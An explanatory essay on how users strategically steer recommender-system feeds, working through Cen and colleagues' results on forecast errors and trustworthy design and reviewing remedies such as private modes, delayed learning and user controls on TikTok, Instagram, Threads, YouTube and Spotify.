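A film viewer who ignores comedies to get more horror gives the platform more clicks and a false record of their tastes. The extra clicks last as long as the platform keeps its algorithm. The false record does harm when the platform uses it to plan a change to that algorithm. Cen and colleagues prove general versions of both effects, though several of their proofs of harm show only that a case of harm exists.

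### When steering helps the platform

A naive user's action is the best one whatever the platform believes, so it also gives the highest worst-case payoff over every belief the platform could hold. A strategic user considers the worst case only among beliefs that their own behaviour could lead to. According to Proposition 6.9, steering helps the platform if the strategic user's way of choosing gives the platform a higher worst-case payoff than the naive user's. This condition comes close to restating the question, but it does show that the two users differ because the strategic one can rule out some beliefs in advance.

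Two corollaries give cases in which the platform never loses:

- The user and the platform have identical payoffs. Whatever plan is best for one is then best for the other.
- The user's payoff equals the value of their engagement to the platform, multiplied by 1 for items they like and −1 for items they dislike. The film example fits this description.

The second corollary holds only if a skipped item brings the platform nothing, a condition that Cen and colleagues leave out. Suppose the platform gets 1 from a watched film and 0.2 from a skipped one, because an advert runs beside it. Suppose also that a user gets 1 from watching a film they like and 0.2 from skipping one they like, and loses 0.2 from skipping one they dislike. A naive user who likes 60% of their feed watches those films and skips the rest. Per film, the platform gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the user gets 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2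 = 0.52. A strategic user steers towards a feed they like 80% of, but has to skip 22 of every 80 films they like to keep it. That user gets 0.58 + 0.22 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.584, while the platform's payoff falls to 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.664.

Cen and colleagues call steering a form of coordination. The user knows their own tastes, but the platform can represent only a few kinds of taste, so the user picks the one that produces the best feed. For example, a diner who avoids pork might ask for the vegetarian menu if a restaurant has no closer option. The diner is satisfied and the restaurant keeps their business, but it wrongly records them as vegetarian.

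This works only if a better feed for the user is also worth more to the platform. It fails in a dispute over a price, and it can fail when users click less to protect their opinions, because a platform that counts clicks gains nothing from that protection. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, such users generally did best by cutting their clicks only when their opinions had drifted too far, which gave the platform a lower payoff than steady clicking. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* finds the same conflict when other people also influence users' opinions.

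### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose the film platform wants to show fewer toxic films and first estimates how this would affect its clicks. Proposition 5.4 describes a case in which the platform predicts that it would lose clicks but would actually gain them.

The user in the proof likes 75% of horror films and 50% of comedies. With 5% exploration, and if acting strategically takes no effort, this user ignores all comedies and gets a horror feed, and the platform gets 0.731 clicks per film. In the horror-only model, the user clicks on 75% of horror films, so the model predicts the platform's current payoff correctly.

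The new algorithm is a tenth as likely as the old one to recommend a toxic film. The proof assumes that the toxic films are the horror films this user likes and the comedies they dislike. As a result, the user would dislike 77% of the films in a horror feed and like 91% of those in a comedy feed.

The horror-only model treats all horrors alike, so the platform expects the user to keep clicking on 75% of them. It forecasts 0.726 clicks per film, 0.7% less than now, because exploration will show the user more comedies. In fact, the user would switch to clicking on comedies and ignoring horrors, and the platform would get 0.892 clicks per film, 22% more than now.

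Part of this error comes from the crude user models and would occur even with a naive user. To separate that part from the error caused by strategic behavior, the table also includes a forecast based on an exact record of which films the user clicked on.

| Clicks per film | Strategic user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|
| Current algorithm | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| Forecast from the platform's user model | 0.726 | 0.750 |
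| Forecast from an exact record of clicks | 0.224 | 0.657 |
| Actual result under the new algorithm | 0.892 | 0.657 |

The exact record gives the right forecast for the naive user but a worse one than the crude model for the strategic user. It correctly implies that the strategic user likes few of the remaining horrors, but wrongly implies that they like no comedies. More exploration would not correct this error, because the platform already shows the user some comedies and the user ignores all of them.

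The gain also depends on the platform learning about the user from scratch. An existing user has already clicked on horrors, which permanently ruled out the comedy-only model. Clicking honestly is then the user's best option and yields 0.657, so the platform would lose rather than gain. If the models include a 1% chance of out-of-genre clicks, the user can still get a comedy feed, but only after ignoring about two horrors for every one the platform has already shown them.

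The proof also relies on a hand-picked set of toxic films. If toxicity were equally common among the films this user likes and dislikes in each genre, horror would remain the better choice and the user would have no reason to switch. The proposition shows that a forecast can have the wrong sign, but not that this is likely.

### Why a tiny change can have a large effect

A strategic user compares whole plans, and two very different plans can be almost equally good. A small change to the algorithm may then make the user switch from one to the other.

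A user might be able to steer their feed towards either news or comedy clips. Suppose they click on 90% of the news items and 30% of the clips, but enjoy each clip more, so the news feed is worth 0.30 per item to them and the comedy feed 0.29. If a small change lowers the value of the news feed to 0.28, the user switches to comedy, and the platform's clicks fall from 0.9 per item to 0.3. A forecast based on past behaviour would have been close to 0.9.

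A small change can do this much damage only if the user is nearly indifferent between two outcomes that the platform values very differently. That can't happen when the user and the platform have identical payoffs. In that case, with very fine user models and no penalty for effort, a change that affects at most 1% of the feed can make the forecast wrong by at most about 0.02, where payoffs range from 0 to 1.

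Proposition 6.13 makes the bad case general. It assumes a platform whose user models are fine enough to match almost any behaviour, so that crude models can't be to blame. For such a platform, there is always some user payoff and some arbitrarily small change of algorithm for which the forecast is wrong by at least

√(ζ² − 4(β − α)),

minus an amount that can be as small as one likes. Here ζ is the largest difference in the platform's payoff between any two user models, each with the feed it leads to. The variance of the platform's payoff from item to item always lies between α and β, whatever the user does. If that variance hardly changes, the forecast can be wrong by nearly the whole range of possible payoffs.

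The proof gives the user a payoff of (V − c)², where V is the platform's payoff and c is a constant. Such a user wants the platform's payoff to be as far above or below c as possible. If c is 0.5 and the platform's average payoff can range from 0.1 to 0.9 with constant variance, the user is indifferent between averages of 0.1 and 0.9. A tiny change to the algorithm can then move the platform's average payoff from 0.9 to 0.1. It is hard to think of a real person with these preferences.

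The theorem also guarantees nothing for a platform that just counts clicks. The variance is 0 for a user who never clicks and 0.25 for one who clicks half the time, so 4(β − α) is 1, and ζ² can't exceed 1. Large errors can still occur on such a platform, as they do with the news and comedy feeds.

### How a better user model can cost the platform clicks

A platform that doubts its forecasts can lower its own payoff by adding user models to describe people more accurately, because a strategic user may be relying on the platform to misread them (Propositions 5.5 and 6.14).

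The proof of Proposition 5.5 uses the example of a user who likes half the horror films and one comedy. Suppose the platform's three original models assume a 99% click rate in any genre a user likes. If the user ignores the comedy, they get a horror feed, and they and the platform each get a payoff of 0.975 × 0.5 = 0.4875 per film. The horror-only model describes this user poorly, because they skip half the horror films, but none of the platform's three models fits better.

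The platform now adds a fourth model, in which the user clicks on half of all films. This model is wrong about comedies, but it fits the skipped horrors so much better that the platform adopts it, and the feed becomes half comedy. To get the horror feed back, the user would have to click on about 85% of horrors, including 35 that they dislike, which would give them a payoff of only 0.15. The user clicks honestly instead, because that gives them 0.255. The platform also gets 0.255, about half of its previous payoff.

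The new model captured how often the user clicks but missed the difference between genres, which was what mattered for the feed. A model with click rates of 50% for horror and 1% for comedy would have avoided this harm, because honest clicking would then lead to a feed with about 96% horror, worth 0.48. Cen and colleagues similarly warn that a larger hypothesis class doesn't remove misspecification unless it includes the user's naive behaviour, and the platform can't easily check in advance whether it does.

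Proposition 6.14 is the general version. Its proof starts with a platform that has only one user model. The user can't affect the feed, so they behave naively, which happens to be best for the platform. The platform then adds a model that fits this behaviour better but leads to a feed the user dislikes. The user changes their behaviour to avoid that feed, and the platform's payoff falls. Cen and colleagues call the example "rather contrived" but consider the principle general. Users look for behaviour that is close to natural for them and that the platform misreads in their favour. If the platform stops misreading it, they must act less naturally.

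### Why naive users are easier to forecast

Naive users behave in the same way under every algorithm, so what a platform learns about them remains true when it changes its own. Proposition 6.15 assumes the same kind of very fine user models as Proposition 6.13. For users who either click or skip, it limits the forecast error to

(2L + 1) · √(2ε),

where ε is the spacing between neighbouring user models and L limits how strongly the feed responds to a change in the platform's belief. With L = 1, the limit is 0.42 for a spacing of 0.01 and 0.042 for a spacing of 0.0001. These are loose limits, but the error goes to zero as the models get finer. For a strategic user in the bad case, it does not.

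The platform must also have shown the user every item at least occasionally, and its new algorithm must not react too sharply to small differences in belief.

Cen and colleagues also state, as Proposition 6.16, that adding user models can't lower the platform's payoff when users are naive. They derive this by assuming that it holds for any fixed behaviour, but the film example violates that assumption. Consider a naive user who likes 80 of 100 horrors and 28 of 100 comedies, on a platform whose models allow a 1% chance of out-of-genre clicks. If the platform has only the horror-only and comedy-only models, it settles on horror-only and gets 0.78 clicks per film. If it adds the everything model, it switches to that model because it fits slightly better, and the payoff drops to 0.54. Adding a badly chosen model can therefore lower the payoff even when users are naive. Strategic users add a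 further problem because they change their behaviour when the models change.

### Testing on old records

Offline, or off-policy, evaluation means judging a new algorithm from data gathered under the old one. Standard methods give more weight to records that the new algorithm would have been more likely than the old one to produce. This corrects for differences in what the two algorithms show, but not for differences in how people respond to each algorithm.

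An evaluator can correct for strategic behavior if it can observe people before they adapt. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a bank that wants to judge a new lending rule from old loan applications. In its model, the bank gives each rejected applicant a few suggested changes, such as paying off some debt, and the chance of approval after each. The applicant can make one of these changes and reapply. The bank therefore sees the applicant's finances before and after the change, and can estimate how hard people find it to make such changes. It uses this estimate to predict who would apply under the new rule, and with what finances.

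In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, the estimates approached the true value of the new rule as the data grew. When Vo and colleagues gave the same method wrong figures for the applicants' costs, the estimates stayed wrong no matter how much data it had. A bank that corrects for strategic behaviour using a bad guess of those costs may therefore be confident in a wrong estimate.

A recommendation platform rarely has an equivalent of the first application. Someone who opens a TikTok account may start steering with the first video, so the platform has no earlier record of how they would behave naturally. The bank also knows that applicants want a loan, while a platform has to infer what users want from the same clicks they use to steer.

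### Testing on live users

An A/B test avoids some of these problems by giving the new algorithm to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. It records how users actually react, but the result depends on whether they have had time to adapt.

In the toxic-film example, existing users would at first keep ignoring comedies, and clicks in the test would fall from 0.731 per film to 0.224. Once these users noticed that steering towards horror no longer worked, they would click honestly, and the figure would rise to 0.657. New accounts would eventually reach 0.892. A platform could therefore reject or approve the same change depending on how long it ran the test and which accounts it included.

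Users also act on what they believe about the algorithm, as the music-player experiment found. People in a small test may not know that anything has changed, but a full launch may bring news coverage and advice from other users. Behaviour in the test would then be a poor guide to behaviour after the launch.

Test results on deployed systems sometimes differ from results after launch, although the known cases have explanations other than strategic users. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report two cases from the games platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but a positive effect afterwards. Changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. The paper gives no figures for either case. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators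 redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was widespread, and that popular items gained further exposure. They add that both versions in a test usually learn from data shaped by the old algorithm, which favours the old version. They recommend a stage in which half the users have each version, to see whether the estimated effect grows with the share of users who have the new one.

Strategic users could bias a platform's test of a change in either direction. If the test ends before users adapt, it will understate the benefit of a change they could have turned to their advantage. It will overstate the benefit of a change that disrupts how they steer their feeds if the platform keeps benefiting for a while from the steering they had already done.

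The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* provides larger and better-measured evidence that old data can mislead. A short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase in engagement persisted for weeks. According to the study, this happened because the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and had rarely shown them any.

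Those users were not hiding their interest, so showing them the videos was enough to reveal it. A strategic user who is avoiding celebrity videos would also skip the boosted ones, reinforcing the platform's mistaken belief that the user isn't interested. Either kind of user could produce the same records, but the two call for different remedies.

Telling people how a company uses their data may also change the data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, examine privacy rules that require companies to disclose when they use people's behaviour to train AI, and to obtain consent. They note that disclosure may alter what people do, and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse. A platform faces the same problems if it tries to learn how users steer its algorithm by surveying them or telling them about it.

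No published study appears to have measured how much of a deployed recommender's forecasting error comes from strategic users. Comparing results before and after a launch can't isolate that share, because creators, training data and the feed all change at once. A platform could come closer to isolating it by giving random groups of users different but accurate descriptions of the same algorithm, then checking whether its forecasts fail more often for some groups.

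## What a platform can do about strategic users

A platform that suspects its users of strategically holding back likes can measure behavior they haven't thought to control. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry imagine Facebook starting to time how long people pause on each post. The pauses are reliable data as long as users don't know they are being timed. Once they find out, they scroll carefully too, and Facebook has to find something else to measure. Cen and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game and expect it to erode trust.

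If users discover that a platform measures viewing time, the damage may be smaller than has been suggested, because viewing time is probably harder to fake than likes. In the music-player experiment, people who were told that listening time counted hardly changed how long they listened on average. A platform can benefit from measuring viewing time without keeping it secret. Secrecy also prevents users from correcting the platform's mistakes about them. Someone who doesn't know that viewing time counts can't work out why the platform keeps showing them car crashes after they stared at one.

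### Why making strategy useless is not enough

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by gaming it. Cen and colleagues point out that a terrible platform can meet this standard. Suppose a film platform shows only films that everyone dislikes. A naive user ignores them all and gets a payoff of 0. A strategic user can't do better, because clicking on a disliked film lowers the payoff by 1 and no pattern of clicks makes the platform show a better film. The platform's data accurately reflect users' preferences, but it gets no clicks.

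More exploration can have a similar but milder effect. Once exploration reaches 25%, the user who likes 80 horrors and 60 comedies gains nothing by clicking strategically, but only because the platform has made the horror feed worse.

### Trustworthy design

Cen and colleagues therefore ask for two things. A platform is κ-trustworthy for a user if:

1. the best strategic plan gives the user no more than naive behaviour does, and
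2. naive behaviour gives the user at least κ.

Both conditions concern long-run payoffs, again under the worst belief the platform could settle on. The number κ is a minimum standard, and the higher it is, the less likely the user is to leave for a competitor. Here is how well several versions of the film platform serve the user who likes 80 horror films and 60 comedies, assuming steering takes no effort.

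| Film platform | Naive payoff | Does steering pay? | Highest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5% exploration | 0.70 | Yes, it gives 0.78 | Not trustworthy |
| Only films that everyone dislikes | 0 | No | 0 |
| Original, 25% exploration | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |
| Accurate click rates for each genre, and a feed that favours the better genre | 0.795 | No | 0.795 |
| Films sorted by decade | 0.985 | No | 0.985 |

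The definition applies to one user at a time, so the original platform is already trustworthy for someone who likes 80 films in each genre (κ = 0.80). The definition also leaves out what users believe, which Cen and colleagues deliberately set aside. This is a large omission because a user who wrongly fears that one click will fill their feed with cats will keep skipping cat videos even on a trustworthy platform.

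Cen and colleagues list three reasons why a platform may fail the test:

- It is misspecified, so none of its user models matches what the user would naturally do.
- The user's wants change in ways the platform can't see. A shopper may want everyday clothes one week and an outfit for a wedding the next.
- The algorithm serves the user badly even when it understands them, for instance by showing far too much of something after a single click.

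In principle, a platform could instead estimate what each user really wants and predict how they would behave under any algorithm. Cen and colleagues doubt that this would work on social media, where people differ widely and there are countless possible feeds. They would rather reduce what users gain from steering than make steering harder, and they suggest two ways to reduce that gain.

A platform can offer several feeds, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. This helps users whose wants change. Suppose a viewer is in the mood for horror on 60% of evenings and for comedy on the rest, and likes 80% of the films that suit the mood and none of the others. Ignoring exploration, honest clicks on the original film platform lead to an even mix and a payoff of 0.40. Clicking only on horror raises the payoff to 0.48, because the feed then suits the mood on 60% of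 evenings. With a separate feed for each mood, the viewer gets 0.80 and has no reason to click strategically.

The feeds have to learn separately for this to work. YouTube lets some users create a custom feed, but adds what they watch there to their ordinary history, which may influence their main recommendations. If the viewer uses a custom feed for comedy and the main one for horror, the comedy clicks could turn the main feed back into an even mix. The payoff would then be 0.56, better than 0.40, but a second account would still raise it to 0.80.

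Meta already offers many alternatives. Its *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists feeds in reverse chronological order, feeds of favourite accounts or friends' posts, and custom feeds on Threads, its text-based social network. Skipping a post doesn't change a purely chronological feed, so users have no reason to do it strategically. They shape that feed by choosing whom to follow.

The other suggestion is better feedback. If a user keeps reporting that recommendations are wrong, the platform learns that its user models don't fit and gets some idea of how to improve them. Giving feedback has to take little effort, and the platform has to act on it. Otherwise users still have a reason to steer recommendations with their clicks.

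Cen and colleagues concede that a platform has little reason to be trustworthy if it gains a lot from steering, rarely needs the data for predictions and isn't worried about losing users. In the film example, the platform would lose clicks by exploring more and gain clicks by sorting by decade.

### Giving a minority more weight

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes for platforms that know little about users' real tastes. In the first, the platform acts as if the minority were larger than it is, much as engineers duplicate rare examples in training data. The platform then more readily classifies a record as a minority user's, so these users can exaggerate less and still be recognised.

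Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a group that distorts its consumption can do at least as well as before in the cold start, and can also do at least as well afterwards. But the two halves of the result rely on different consumption plans, so the group isn't guaranteed both at once. The majority may also lose, because the platform will mistake more of its members for minority users.

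Giving minority users extra weight can cause the distortion it is meant to relieve. In the example with majority, mainstream and minority items, minority users had a reason to skip mainstream items only if they made up at least 44% of the population. Suppose their real share is 30% and the platform counts it as 45%. Skipping then becomes an equilibrium, with payoffs of 2.10 for minority users and 1.57 for majority users, compared with 2.40 and 2.49 if everybody is honest. Honesty is still an equilibrium, so the extra weight makes the worse outcome possible but not certain.

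### An automatic private mode

The platform could also promise to ignore what users do with certain items, and switch on a private mode whenever one appears. Users could then watch these items without worrying about how this would affect their feed. Mainstream items are good candidates because nearly everyone likes them, so watching one reveals little about the viewer.

Of the 100 TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed, 28 said a private mode would change what they watched. Ten would watch things they don't want to be associated with, nine would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, and nine would explore more. Another 14 would change nothing because they didn't want a less personal feed.

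Since February 2023, Spotify has had a button that lets users manually exclude listening they don't want reflected in their recommendations, such as music for sleeping, music for their children, or songs played by someone who shares the account (Spotify, *Exclude from Your Taste Profile*, 2023). Without the button, a parent who wanted to protect their recommendations might have to play the children's songs somewhere else.

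Restricting one player's options can create new equilibria. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody has a better alternative, so taking an alternative away can make a bad outcome stable. Haupt and colleagues claim otherwise when they argue that a promise to ignore some items can't introduce a new, worse equilibrium. In the game below, each number is the payoff to both the user and the platform.

| | Always show mainstream items | Always show niche items | Use the viewing record |
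|---|---|---|---|
| User is honest | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| User exaggerates | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Whatever the user does, the platform does better by using the record than by always showing niche items, so it will not choose the latter. The user then does best by being honest, and the platform's best response to honesty is to show mainstream items. Both sides therefore get a payoff of 3 in the only equilibrium.

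Now the platform promises not to use the record. If the user exaggerates and the platform shows niche items, both get 1, and either would get 0 by changing alone. The promise therefore creates a second equilibrium, worth a third as much as the first.

Promising to ignore the record can't help a platform that shares its users' interests and correctly anticipates their behaviour, because such a platform could already choose to ignore the record. Whether the promise helps a naive platform depends on the case.

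In Haupt and colleagues' example, a private mode for mainstream items restores the 0.3 in payoff that minority users lost by skipping them. But Haupt and colleagues note that minority users lose out later, because the platform may stop showing minority items to users with blank records. This loss is large if the platform chooses only between majority and minority items. When 45% of users are in the minority, a minority user's payoff from later recommendations falls from 1.80 to 0.51, and their total payoff falls from 2.10 to 1.08. A majority user's total rises from 1.57 to 2.63.

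Minority users lose nothing if the platform can also recommend mainstream items when it is unsure about a user. The payoffs are then 2.40 and 2.49, the same as when everyone is honest. A private mode for mainstream items therefore works best if the platform keeps recommending those items.

### Redesigning the cold start

A platform can also change what it shows newcomers. Haupt and colleagues compare items by how much everyone likes them, which makes the cold start more enjoyable, and by how sharply they divide groups of users, which makes later recommendations more accurate. Few items score high on both, and in the paper's example mainstream items are the least informative.

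Whether showing only mainstream items is better than the original mix depends on how long users stay. If the platform shows newcomers only mainstream items and continues with them afterwards, then at a future weight of 2 every user gets 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.70, which is more than the original mix gives even when everybody is honest. But the platform never learns which users prefer majority items. Once the future weight exceeds about 9.4, majority users do better with the original mix, provided everybody is honest. Minority users never do, because they like mainstream and minority items equally.

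### Responding slowly

A platform can also discourage steering by waiting before it acts on what users do. In the approach of Haghtalab and colleagues, it bases each recommendation only on what the user did at least D rounds ago. To keep what a user will sacrifice in any round below ε, it is enough to set

D = T · ln(T/ε),

rounded up, where T is the user's effective horizon. For a limit of 0.05, this gives:

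| User's effective horizon | Sufficient delay |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 53 rounds |
| 100 rounds | 761 rounds |
| 1,000 rounds | 9,904 rounds |

Waiting makes the platform learn more slowly. The simplest method is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, which can multiply the platform's loss by D. Collecting reactions in batches often results in a smaller loss. In the pricing problem, for example, the user's horizon then adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. The platform also needs to know the horizon. For pricing and for one kind of security problem, Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement by running several copies with increasingly long delays and combining what the copies learn, but the loss is larger.

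The delay also hurts honest users. With a delay of 53 rounds, a newcomer's first reaction would have no effect until they had seen dozens more items. That might take an hour on TikTok, but a year for someone who watches one film a week.

Delay also does not stop users from steering recommendations in ways that don't reduce their enjoyment. The guarantee only limits how much enjoyment a user will give up to steer, and a user gives up none by withholding a like. Delay is therefore more useful for protecting data on viewing time than data on likes.

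Cen and colleagues object that delay won't affect users who care only about the long run. Delay probably works best against casual users, who are the least likely to behave strategically, and worst against people who have looked after the same account for years.

### Asking users what they want

Several platforms introduced more direct controls in 2025 and 2026. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) announced Manage Topics, which lets users adjust how often they see videos on more than ten popular topics but doesn't let them remove a topic entirely. TikTok also extended its keyword filters to cover similar words.

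In December 2025, Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* presented Your Algorithm, a feature that started with Reels, the app's short videos. It shows users the topics that Instagram's AI infers they like and lets them add or remove topics. An Engadget reporter who tried it for *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding.

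Other controls let users make requests in plain language. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), Threads users in four countries can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Threads then adjusts their feed for three days. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

YouTube's custom feeds also start from a written request, such as one for guided meditations under ten minutes. They became available to US users in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). Social Media Today says a later update allows up to eight at once. Spotify announced an editable Taste Profile in March 2026, which it would test first with paying users in New Zealand, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to let users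 edit the algorithm behind their personalized recommendations*.

Letting users make requests in plain language can help with misspecification because they can describe a distinction that the platform's categories leave out. If the film platform let the user choose horror and kept to that choice, honest clicking would give 0.795. If the user could ask for films from the 1980s and the platform understood, honest clicking would give 0.985.

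How well a user's request to the algorithm works depends on how much weight the platform gives it. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta has not disclosed how it weighs Dear Algo requests against other signals. If clicks still count for more, users have as much reason as before to be careful about what they click. Dear Algo requests expire after three days, which suits someone avoiding spoilers better than someone with a lasting dislike of cat videos. The requests are also public, so they are of little use to people who want to keep an interest private.

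TikTok, Meta and YouTube describe these controls but don't report whether people click more honestly once they have them. Audits have shown that "not interested" buttons can remove unwanted topics, but a person who uses such a button may still skip videos they enjoy. A platform could test this by giving a control to a random half of its users, then telling some people in each half that viewing time will count for more. If the control reduces strategic behaviour, this message should change viewing less among people who have the control.

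### The platform as a designer of rules

In *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should approach such problems through mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have private information and their own interests. The designer first chooses a social choice function, which ranks outcomes according to what everybody wants, and then looks for rules under which people bring about a highly ranked outcome by pursuing their own interests. Auctions do this partly through what bidders pay, but a platform usually can't charge or pay people according to the tastes they report.

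Boutilier and colleagues expect little strategic behaviour from users, and even less if more two-way communication about preferences increases trust. This is only a prediction, but it supports the case for better feedback and plain-language requests.

They expect creators to behave more strategically. In their example, five users prefer one creator, three prefer another, and any creator with fewer than four users leaves the platform. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves and three users lose the content they like best. If it sends one of the five to the second creator, both creators stay. But if the platform asks creators how many users they need, each has a reason to exaggerate a little.

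The user whom the platform reassigns may also have a reason to steer. Suppose this user gets 0.60 per item from their favourite creator and 0.55 from the second creator, and three other users would each lose 0.50 per item if the second creator left. The reassigned user loses 0.05 per item, but the reassignment prevents a total loss of 1.50 for the others. If the platform responds to skips, the reassigned user can skip the second creator's videos until the platform shows their favourite again, and the second creator leaves. If the platform ignores skips, steering doesn't work, but the user gets a slightly worse feed for other people's benefit.

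The social choice function determines whether that is acceptable. Boutilier and colleagues consider choosing this function one of the hardest parts of the problem, and they warn that a platform may have a conflict of interest when it both sets the rules and profits from the result.
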